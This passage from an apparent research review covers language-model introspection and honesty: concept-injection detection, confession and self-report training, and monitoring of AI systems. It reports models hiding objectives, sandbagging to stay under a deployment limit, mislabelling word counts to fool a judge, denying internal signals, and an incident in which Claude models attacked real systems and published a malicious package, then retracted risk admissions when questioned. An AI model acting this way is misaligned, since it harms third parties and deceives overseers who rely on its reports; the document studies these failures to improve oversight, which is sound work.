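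The ordinary detection mechanism has two stages. By default, a group of "gate" features pushes Gemma to answer that there was no injection. An injection activates some of a very large number of other features, each of which responds weakly to particular kinds of change. Together, the activated features suppress the gates. When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their levels without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' suppressed levels into trials without an injection, Gemma reported one up to 25 percent of the time.

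This mechanism develops in post-training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a copy from each stage of training, it appeared after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. Training on the better responses alone did not produce it, and neither did training on pairs in which the "better" and "worse" labels were randomly shuffled. No single subject in the training data was necessary, so the mechanism seems to be a by-product of learning to prefer one response over another.

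### Detection that the model denies

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected concept injections internally but denied them in its answers. They injected a concept only during the first exchange of a conversation and asked about it in the second, so the model could detect the injection only from the record of its earlier hidden states.

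When asked directly, the model reported 0.3 percent of injections. The logit lens, which converts hidden states into word scores, showed clear signs of detection in the middle layers, but these signs faded in the last few layers. When the prompt included an accurate explanation of how a model might introspect, the model reported about 40 percent of injections, while the false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

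The explanation did not have to be accurate. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post about the work, reports that incorrect, vague and poetic prompts about "resonance and echoes" shifted the model's answers by similar amounts. The prompt probably helped by making a yes answer more acceptable, not by teaching the model how to examine itself.

As in the Volvo case, a developer who relied on the model's plain answer would have missed information that was inside it.

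### A bias toward yes

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, which would raise the number of yes answers even if the model detected nothing. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while Claude answered unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. But according to Macar and colleagues, Victor Godet found in 2025 that injections pushed Mistral 22B toward yes about as strongly on questions such as whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3 as on the question of whether it detected an injection.

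Godet then had the model identify where in a text the injection occurred, a test without yes-or-no answers. The model did better than chance. A general push toward yes can't explain this result, because such a push contains no information about the location.

Macar and colleagues found further evidence against a simple bias. They took pairs of easily detected concepts and subtracted one concept's vector from the other's. For 23 percent of the pairs, both the resulting vector and its opposite triggered detection. This could not happen if detection depended only on how far a vector pushed the model along a single "yes" direction.

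In a variant of this problem called "causal bypassing", an injection causes the model to give an accurate report without drawing on the state it reports. For example, a vector for love can make a model say "love" when asked what it is thinking about, even if it has registered nothing about its own state. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, who described the problem in 2025, consider the detection question the strongest existing test against it, because a vector for, say, bread has no obvious connection with the idea of an injected thought.

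### Noticing something odd

A harder objection is that the models may detect only that something is unusual, not that anyone has changed their internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The report must depend on privileged access, by which they mean information that isn't available from the input. It must also come from second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own first-order state, for example that someone has altered it.

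Privileged access is not enough to show that a system represents its own state as altered. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state become unusually large. The program could detect injections reliably, but it would not represent its own state as altered.

To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's result when they only had to distinguish injections from normal trials. Both models often described the new trials as injections when they had no option to report a manipulated prompt.

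That error is partly understandable, since a prompt about an obsession does change a model's hidden states, and the model had no better answer to choose. But the models did little better when Singh and colleagues offered "manipulated prompt" as a third answer, so these models evidently could not identify the source of the disturbance. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

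Singh and colleagues' result removes one of the main reasons for believing that the models can introspect. It doesn't show that they lack introspection because, as Singh and colleagues accept, a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them. Godet's location test doesn't answer their objection, because a general sensitivity to anything unusual could also help a model find the right place. However, Lindsey found that Claude could name a word injected during a sentence and still copy the sentence correctly, which shows some separation between injected content and text. Singh and colleagues could not run their version on Claude, because only Anthropic can inject vectors into it.

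In some tests, models predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' own hidden states. In one, a model saw sentences labeled according to its hidden states, then had to label new ones. A simple classifier that used only the words, before the network had processed them, did as well as the model. In another, the labels recorded how strongly the model held to a fact when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B predicted one set of these labels with 48 percent accuracy, while a classifier that used only the names involved reached 57 percent. Neither test shows that the models drew on their internal states to predict the labels.

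### What the model says about the injection

Detecting an injection and identifying its content seem to be separate abilities. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found in 2026 that models with public weights could often detect an injection but made up its content, favoring common, concrete words such as "apple". They also found that some, but not all, of the apparent detection could come from the model judging the prompt's text to be unusual.

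Macar and colleagues likewise traced detection and naming to largely different layers. Naming is less impressive, because adding a bread vector late in a model tends to make it write "bread" anyway.

A model that detects a disturbance but invents its content could still alert an overseer, though its explanation would be misleading. Lindsey gives a similar warning about successful trials, in which Claude sometimes added that an injected thought felt "overly intense" or that it was having an emotional response. The experiment could not check either statement.

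### Replications across models

Attempts to repeat Lindsey's experiment have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found no effect and suggests that Anthropic's post-training may give Claude an ability that Llama lacks. Yet Singh and colleagues found a higher detection rate in the smaller Llama 3.1 70B than Lindsey had found in Claude. The outcome seems to depend on the model and on details such as the prompt and injection strength. *Introspection or entropy*, another replication on a public model, agrees that the results meet Lindsey's criteria of accuracy and grounding but argues that they fail the other two.

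In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026), who works at the AI welfare research organization Eleos, repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results each alternative explanation could account for. Shiller also examined how models' trained denials of having mental states affect the results. Shiller calls the evidence "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. Only developers can test the most promising candidates for introspection, so Shiller argues that they should have to show that their models differ from those already tested.

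The low false-alarm rate in Lindsey's experiments and the detection mechanism found by Macar and colleagues are good evidence that some reports depend on internal states. They don't establish that the model represents those states as its own, and a mechanism that responds to anything unusual would fit most of the results.

### Predicting one's own behavior

Self-prediction tests avoid the artificial setting of concept injection. Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict facts about their own responses to a prompt, such as which of two options they would choose. For each model, they also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behavior better than the second did. After further training changed GPT-4o's behavior, its predictions fit the new behavior better than the old, even though that training included no self-prediction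 questions.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access, this time in frontier models. It introduces tests designed to separate a model's knowledge of its own tendencies from what an outsider could infer about them.

But in the comparisons between models described earlier, *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage, and Ashuach and colleagues' probes showed only a small one, on factual questions. Self-prediction advantages probably exist, but they depend on the model and on what it has to predict.

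A model can also predict its own answer without observing itself. It has the network that would produce the answer, so it can partly work the answer out and describe it, much as a person might predict their reply to a question by thinking of one. Singh and colleagues accept that this simulation provides privileged access but not second-order computation. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know what a model will do.

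Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, then asked the models how much weight they gave each feature. The answers were accurate, and they could not have come from general knowledge because the weights were random. But the models may have been drawing on facts about themselves stored during training rather than monitoring their decisions as they made them.

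Predictions of accuracy can also miss errors that a model makes consistently. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions similar to those in training, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how concentrated their possible answers were on one option, so a model could be confident in an answer it consistently got wrong. Yona and colleagues' standard for expressing doubt has the same limitation.

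Models also seem to learn little about their general abilities from experience. Variengien found that recent models underestimated themselves, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their overall capability. Letting models search the web and test themselves with code barely changed their estimates.

### The dispute over what counts

Some of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" account, in which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state to the report. They see no sign that a model's description of how it wrote a poem depends on the actual process. But they accept as a minimal form of introspection a case where a model correctly infers its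 temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

The model infers its sampling temperature from what it has written. If the text is wild, the temperature is probably high. Anyone else could infer the same from the text, so this example would fail Lindsey's internality criterion. Grace Kind points out that the inference can also easily go wrong. If someone inserts a plain sentence about elephants as the model's reply while the temperature is high, the model will judge its temperature from a sentence it didn't write.

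In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of compute or less. In their experiments, models reasoning about their own temperature appeared to meet the lightweight definition but did not meet this one.

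Whether a report counts as introspection can also depend on who the third party is. A user who sees only the text cannot detect a concept injection, so a model that reports one would have an advantage over the user. A developer who can read the hidden states might detect it more reliably than the model, and with less computation, by using a simple rule like the one Singh and colleagues describe. The same report could then count as introspection to the user but not to the developer.

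Song and colleagues ask the more useful question for oversight, because it compares the model's report with what an overseer could learn without it. A report can meet the lightweight definition and add nothing to what an overseer could learn by reading the model's output. The lightweight definition is still useful for separating reports that depend on the model's states from ones that are merely plausible.

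### Claims of subjective experience

The same problems are more serious when a model claims to have feelings or experiences. In 2025 Cameron Berg and colleagues prompted language models to focus on their own processing, and many then described subjective experience. In one model, suppressing features associated with deception and role-play made such claims more common, and strengthening those features made the claims rarer. These results might suggest that the models believe they are conscious and normally hide it.

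But suppressing the features may have effects that their labels don't describe. It could weaken a trained habit of denying experience, or make the model more likely to write about itself the way people usually write about their own minds. Removing Gemma's refusal direction made both correct and false reports of injected thoughts more common. Macar and colleagues could distinguish the correct reports from the false ones because they knew which trials contained an injection. Researchers have no trials in which a model is known to have or lack experiences, so they can't calculate a false-alarm rate for claims of experience.

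Even a model that sincerely represents itself as conscious could be mistaken. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* explains that experiments on introspection still matter here because stronger evidence that a system can introspect might lead people to give more weight to its testimony about what it feels. Success in detecting an injected word would be a weak basis for trusting such testimony, since reporting an injected word is very different from reporting a feeling.

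### What a positive result would mean for honesty

If a future model detected and correctly named every injected concept, with no false alarms, this would show that some of its reports depend on its internal states, which is necessary for an overseer to learn about those states by asking. It would not show that the model can report its goals or the reasons for a decision, because these may be spread across many states and involve different mechanisms. Claude's two abilities in Lindsey's experiments already seem to depend on different layers.

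It also wouldn't show that the model reports what it detects. The Qwen model denied most injections despite the signal in its middle layers. As with Gemma's self-check in the Volvo case, the experiment can't show whether these denials were dishonest or only mistaken. A model may also fail the test because it has no access to the state in question.

The injection experiments also give the model little incentive to lie. Honesty matters most when telling the truth has a downside for the model, such as losing a reward or the chance to finish a task. Researchers could test honesty under these conditions by injecting a concept and rewarding the model for denying that it detects the concept. They would first need to establish that the model reliably reports the concept without the reward. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the model was concealing the concept or had failed to detect it.

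Lindsey suggests that models with more awareness of their own states might explain their decisions more accurately, but might also become better at deceiving people. The ability to report on internal states is therefore useful for oversight only if the model also tends to report them truthfully. Training models to confess their mistakes and misconduct is one attempt to create that tendency.

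## Training models to report honestly on themselves

A model that can detect its own misconduct may still have no incentive to report it. Most attempts to create that incentive keep the model's architecture and change its training, either by rewarding different statements or by giving the model different examples to imitate. If these attempts succeed, honest reporting depends more on training than on a dedicated monitoring component, provided the model already has the information it needs.

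### A second output scored only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write a "confession" after its answer. The model first answers the user and receives a reward based on the answer's correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. A system message then prompts the model to write the confession, which must list every explicit or implicit instruction it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

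A separate judge model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and reports it keeps any reward it got by cheating.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, then labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" regardless of their actual length. A judge that miscounts words might accept the labels. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement and that its first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

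### Why admitting misconduct can pay

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the incentive with a hard programming problem. An honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick that exploits the scoring has a 50 percent chance of earning the reward. Training therefore favors the trick. The confession judge may be just as easy to fool, accepting a false denial half the time. Honesty is still the better policy if the judge accepts a true admission more often than that. If it accepts 90 percent of true admissions, the expected rewards after using the trick are:

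| Confession | Reward for answer | Reward for confession | Total | Total if admitting forfeits the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the trick | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Denies the trick | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With separate rewards, the model earns clearly more by admitting the trick than by denying it. If it lost its reward for the answer by admitting the trick, it would earn slightly more by denying it. But separating the rewards doesn't discourage the trick, because an honest attempt followed by an equally convincing confession would earn only 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0.

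Barak and colleagues expect judges to accept true admissions more often than false denials, because checking the fault named in an admission is easier than searching a whole answer for every possible fault. But a judge that can't find the fault in the answer will fail to notice that the confession omits it. If the judge accepted 95 percent of false denials, denying a fault would earn more reward than admitting it, and training would teach the model to lie. A model might also learn to admit a minor fault and leave out a serious one.

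The argument also fails when the model doesn't know that it made a mistake. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it broke an instruction. Even with a perfect judge, the model would do best to claim that it complied, because that would be right 80 percent of the time. The violations in the other 20 percent of cases would go unadmitted. The model could record its doubt under "uncertainties", but a model that wrongly felt sure it had complied would have no doubt to record.

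OpenAI tested an unreliable judge by training a model on word-count tasks like the letter, with a weaker model judging both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, so the judge missed more of its failures as training went on. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure. This supports the argument, but in a favorable case. The model could probably tell that it hadn't counted carefully, and a judge can easily check a sentence once the confession points to it. A subtle error in a long proof would be harder for the model to notice and for the judge to check.

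### What confession training added

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct such as cheating, breaking instructions and making things up. These tasks differed from those in training. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4 percent of cases.

This figure is a share of all cases, including those without misconduct. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it left about 9 percent of its misconduct unadmitted, and if it misbehaved in one case in ten, it left 44 percent.

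OpenAI attributes almost all of these omissions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realized it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore seems to make a model more willing to report the mistakes it recognizes, but not much better at recognizing them.

The January 2026 follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its reports were mostly correct before training and changed little afterward. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to identify the misconduct as the reason it had failed an objective, rather than report uncertainty about whether the misconduct had occurred. If training had only made the model more likely to confess, false confessions would also have increased, so the model probably already had some of the relevant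 information.

Results got worse on one set of tests for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The model had learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. But the omission matters, because an overseer can find wrong answers by marking the test, while the motive is much harder to establish.

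It is unclear whether confessions draw on the model's internal states. They worked even when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, so they don't require rereading such reasoning, though the model could still be relying on rereading its answer. A model writing a confession can also use the hidden states from its earlier work. Barak and colleagues suggested testing whether this helps by comparing confessions about a model's own transcripts with confessions about another model's transcripts, but they had not yet done so.

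In tests where a hint or bias might have influenced an answer, a monitor that read the model's confession often did worse at detecting the influence than one that read its written reasoning. OpenAI did not design confessions for this purpose, but access to hidden states should be especially useful for detecting an influence that leaves no trace in the answer.

### From small mistakes to hidden objectives

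In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit much smaller failures. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, used 770 short examples based on school-level questions. In half, the model gave a false answer, then admitted it was false when the user asked whether it was true. In the other half, it gave a correct answer and confirmed it. The training covered both the initial answer and the follow-up reply, so the model learned to make the mistakes as well as admit them.

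The researchers then gave the model long tasks, such as arranging travel, along with an objective that the system prompt told it to keep secret. Afterward, they asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored its answers using F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The original model scored 0, and the trained model scored 0.98. When asked follow-up questions, the trained model also revealed 28 to 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. But the trained model pursued hidden objectives just as successfully as before.

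The training generalized widely, since admitting a secret objective is very different from correcting a trivia answer. However, the objective was in the model's prompt, and the model admitted having it whether or not it had achieved it, so it was reporting its instructions more than what it had done.

A trained copy that read transcripts from the original GPT-4.1 was only slightly worse at detecting hidden objectives. Since it had not produced those transcripts, most of the ability to detect the objectives probably came from reading them. The copy was considerably worse at recovering details, so having done the task may help with that. But the copy was reading the work of a model with different training, which could also explain the difference.

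The trained model may have made some of the admissions because it was less inclined to obey the system prompt, which required secrecy. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the trained model followed the system prompt 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. Li, Phuong and Tan think the drop in obedience contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the model learned something about honesty. The researchers used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, so its beliefs conflicted with the facts. When they trained it to describe its answers according to the facts, it mostly stopped admitting hidden objectives. Much of the effect returned when they trained it to describe its answers according to its mistaken beliefs instead. This means that mainly honesty, rather than accuracy, carried over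 to admitting hidden objectives.

The mistakes also had to be ones the model would make itself. When the false answers were supplied and the model was trained only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task. All the objectives in the study came from prompts, so the results may not extend to goals that a model acquires in training and can't easily put into words.

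### Flagging misconduct as it happens

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained models to report their own misconduct as it happens, without being asked. They generated examples in 45 simulated workplaces and similar settings, where an agent had instructions to pursue a hidden side task while doing its main job. Wherever the agent took a step toward the side task, they inserted a call to a reporting tool. They trained each model on about 400 pairs of examples.

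They tested the models in 15 other settings, with tasks about twice as long as those in training. Their main measure was how often an agent completed the hidden task without detection:

| Model | Before training | After training | Approximate share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% | 58% |

The last column is an estimate that assumes the agents completed the hidden task as often after training as before, and did not flag it before training. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the training preserved GPT-4.1's success rate.

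They also compared self-flagging with an outside monitor of equal ability, using GPT-4.1 to watch a GPT-4.1 agent. The monitor did worse than self-flagging even when they let it raise false alarms on 5 percent of innocent runs, while self-flagging produced almost none. Across the three agents, the GPT-4.1 monitor missed 38 to 46 percent of the misconduct that self-flagging caught. Training the monitor on the same examples did not close the gap, nor did letting it read the agent's private reasoning.

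This is strong evidence that self-flagging can be useful, but not that it draws on internal states. The agent was given the instruction to pursue the hidden task, while the monitor had to infer it from the agent's outputs. The results across tasks fit this explanation. Self-flagging did better when each step looked ordinary, as when an agent kept choosing a more expensive supplier, but the monitor did as well or better when a single action was recognizably harmful. A fairer test of whether the agent has privileged access to its internal states would give the monitor the same instruction.

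Trained agents also flagged misconduct that nobody had requested. In one test, the agent managed a company's email and discovered that an executive planned to replace it. It had a general goal but no instruction to misbehave. Agents trained on more examples flagged their misconduct more reliably. They could not simply have been repeating an instruction, although they could still read about the conflict in the emails.

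Lee and colleagues wanted the models to naturally follow covert misconduct with a call to the tool, not to make them honest. They chose this narrower goal partly because broader training can have side effects. When they trained GPT-4.1 to ignore hidden side tasks, its compliance with harmless system instructions fell from 97 to 4 percent.

The habit of self-reporting depends on the model recognizing its conduct as misconduct. Agents flagged the side task less often when the prompt presented it as routine work. Outside monitors missed harmful actions hidden among many innocent ones. Combining self-reporting with outside monitoring gave the best protection.

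### Training a reflection that nobody requests

*Verbalizable Representations*, the Anthropic study of the J-space, describes counterfactual reflection training, which trains a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks and stopped each attempt at a random turn. They then added a question, such as what the most honest next step would be.

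To produce a good reply, the researchers gave the same model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the situation. They then removed the principles from the example and trained the model on the reply alone. None of the examples covered how to behave if the interruption never came.

The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. The model had to continue each transcript by writing a progress report. The other used 100 scenarios in which the model played a professional with a hidden instruction to deceive, and a user asked an innocent question. Another language model scored the replies from 0 (open disclosure) to 1 (active deception).

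After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the J-space before the model replied. The researchers removed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second, from both the original and the trained model:

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
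| Hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the words undid about five sixths of the improvement and had no effect on the original model, so the added representations were responsible for most of the gain. In the second test, removing the words made both models more deceptive, but the trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the original and kept about three quarters of its advantage. Most of the improvement in that test must depend on something else, perhaps words missing from the list or changes that the lens can't detect.

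The training generalized beyond the trained reply, since it changed behavior in situations where the model had only learned what to say if asked. The subject matter was less new, because some training examples also showed an agent that had just done something dishonest. The tests didn't require special access to internal states, since the planted bug and the deceptive instruction were both in the text. The added representations seem to have made the model more likely to act honestly on what it had read.

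### Teaching a model to describe its own internals

Other researchers have trained models directly on descriptions of hidden states. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, began with directions in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B whose meanings automated tools had already worked out, such as "city names". They inserted each direction into a model's input as if it were a word and trained the model to describe it. A language model then scored descriptions of new directions out of 100:

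| Model describing Llama 3.1 8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after first learning to map the smaller model's hidden states onto its own | 74.1 |

The researchers see this as evidence of privileged access, because the model described itself better than a much larger model could. But its predecessor described it just as well, and the mapping removed most of the larger model's disadvantage. Having similar hidden states seems to matter more than being the same model. The larger model was further behind on complete hidden states, which were absent from the training, but the predecessor again did about as well as the model itself.

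The researchers also chose the state and gave it to the models, so the models didn't have to notice anything about themselves while doing another task. The results show that a model can learn to translate hidden states into words, but an overseer would want more than that from a self-report.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to report behaviors learned in training. They implanted known behaviors in hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its own behavior. They tested the adapter on 56 other models that had concealed behaviors and had been trained not to confess them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behavior in 59 percent of attempts, compared with 53 percent using the next-best tool.

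The adapter was less successful with a replica of the bias-exploiting model in which the Jacobian lens had revealed "reward" and "bias". It drew out 16 of the replica's 52 implanted habits but never the goal behind them. Reading a model's internal states may therefore reveal signs of a goal that a trained self-report leaves out.

Adapters can also produce confident false reports. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested introspection adapters on versions of Qwen3-14B with seven different hidden behaviors. The share of correct reports ranged from 100 percent to zero. Where the adapter failed, more than 95 percent of its reports described behaviors the model didn't have.

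Their alternative is to train a separate adapter for each model. They compute the average difference between the model's hidden states on its training data and on ordinary prompts, then train the adapter to keep the hidden states close to that direction while the model describes itself. This detected all seven behaviors and roughly halved the rate of false reports. A random direction produced no correct reports, so the reports depended on a particular internal state. But the researchers had to use the training data to find that state and then keep it active, so the method is more like a probe that outputs sentences than a model observing itself.

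Training a model to describe its behavior can also change that behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models on records of the models' past behavior. The models became better at predicting the kinds of behavior in the records, but their behavior changed, so their predictions partly described their earlier behavior. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behavior.

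A model's self-descriptions can sometimes keep up with changes in its behavior. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B learned to explain its answers to questions that contained hints. When at least 70 percent of the training explanations agreed with the model's current behavior, its explanations matched that behavior more closely than they matched the original model's behavior. At 60 percent or below, its explanations matched neither.

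*Would this change your answer?* found that the form of the report matters too. Models that learned to predict whether a specific change to a prompt would alter their behavior also improved on a type of test absent from their training. When models instead learned to write open-ended explanations, these helped weaker models predict the explaining model's behavior but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often false.

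### False confessions and separate reporters

Training a model to admit hidden goals may lead it to invent them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model with no implanted misbehavior that confessed to a specific, sinister-sounding aim. Its false confessions usually involved maximizing engagement or collecting data, and their details largely followed the wording of the question. A developer who counted only correct confessions would miss this problem, so tests also need to include models with no implanted misbehavior.

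Honesty training may also alter the behavior it is supposed to reveal, a problem that a separate reporting part can solve. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter that stays off while the model does its main task. The software switches the adapter on afterward to review the work, so training the reporter can't change how the model does the task. According to Kutsyk and Zieliński, this method detected 96 percent of cases in a test based on a Llama model with a hidden objective. The adapter still has to learn from examples what an honest report looks like.

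## What human overseers gain from a system's own monitoring

Human overseers can learn about an AI system from its stated confidence, its written reasoning, its answers to questions about itself, and readings of its hidden states. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists both ordinary mistakes and unauthorized actions among the things an overseer may need to detect.

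*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), an AISI report based partly on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterward. A signal may suit one of these jobs but not another. For example, a signal that takes a specialist a week to interpret can help an investigation but comes too late to stop an action in progress.

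### Four signals in one incident

In 2026 Anthropic compared all four signals while investigating how Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had instructions saying they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The signals gave very different pictures of whether the model knew it was on the real internet:

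| Signal | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Called 72% of the evidence part of a simulation and 1% real |
| Stated confidence | A 5% chance that a target was real, lowered to 1–2% when challenged |
| Answers to questions | Up to 88% acknowledged possible real-world effects early on, but almost none did when the package went out |
| Hidden states | A "this is real" signal in 19% of the actions where the model called its environment simulated |

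Anthropic first reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic later decided that the model's reasoning had been biased, and that Claude's statements alone did not justify such strong claims about its beliefs.

The main sign of bias came from other copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic showed them the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the conversation, and they judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies answered a direct question and had not read that the exercise was offline. It would also help to know how often they call a simulated system real. But the model could evidently recognize much of the evidence as real when it had no task to finish.

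The model's answers to follow-up questions depended on who it thought would read them. When Anthropic described a question as a private note, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent. When the model admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model then withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 percent of the time.

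The hidden-state readings suggest the model may have had doubts it did not express. Anthropic treats them as weak evidence because the tool that produced them, which turns hidden states into paragraphs of text, can invent content. The readings would not be a reliable warning until researchers know how often the same signal appears in exercises that really are simulated.

Anthropic says it still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but both were misleading in this incident. Rerunning the model with altered evidence was more informative because it doesn't depend on the model's reports about itself being accurate. At one point in the transcript, stronger signs of a real system made those reports more accurate. The share of runs in which the reports noted that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent,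 but the share in which the model acted outside its sandbox remained at about 45 percent.

### When two checks miss the same errors

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two checks each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. If the misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that gets past both checks is

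*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each one misses. With *m* = 0.2:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

If the two checks' failures have a correlation of 0.5, the second check misses 60 percent of the errors that got past the first. An independent check that missed 60 percent of all errors would catch just as many of them, so an overseer might do better with a much weaker monitor that fails for different reasons.

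Adding more checks of the same kind may hardly help. Two checks' misses would have a correlation of 0.5 if one error in nine always escaped both checks and each check independently missed 10 percent of the rest. Adding a third such check would lower the share of errors missed by every check only from 12 to 11.2 percent.

A monitor inside a system can share the system's faults. If it has the same weights, it has the same gaps in knowledge, and models are also lenient toward work they have just produced. The copies of Mythos 5 had the same weights as the original but reached a different conclusion, so the fault in that case came largely from the context. A fresh copy can therefore check a model's work more independently than the model itself can.

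More information usually helps an outside monitor, but reading a model's own account of events can lead the monitor to repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught these behaviors reliably. One remedy would be to have the monitor judge the raw evidence before it reads the model's explanation.

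### What an inside monitor can add

Despite these shared faults, an inside monitor may have information that an outside one lacks, as when an agent flags a hidden instruction that its individual actions don't reveal. It can also require very little extra compute, because the model has already computed its hidden states. A verifier head like Alves and Vermeersch's adds only a few thousand multiplications per answer.

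A monitor that uses little compute can select what a more compute-intensive one reviews. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other incidents this way. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, to Claude for review.

But if the reviewer sees only what the filter flags, an error gets through when either of them misses it. If each misses 20 percent of errors, together they would miss 36 percent if their misses were independent and 28 percent if the correlation were 0.5. Overlapping misses lower the total here, but both rates are worse than the 20 percent the reviewer would miss by checking everything. The filter saves money but lets more errors through, so it makes sense mainly when nobody could afford to review everything.

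A system's own monitoring can also help its overseers if the system has a safe way to act on what it detects. In another of the incidents, an internal research model lost access to its assigned target and went looking for it on the internet. The model reasoned for about 50,000 tokens about whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It then attacked several outside systems and stopped when it recognized a real company's name.

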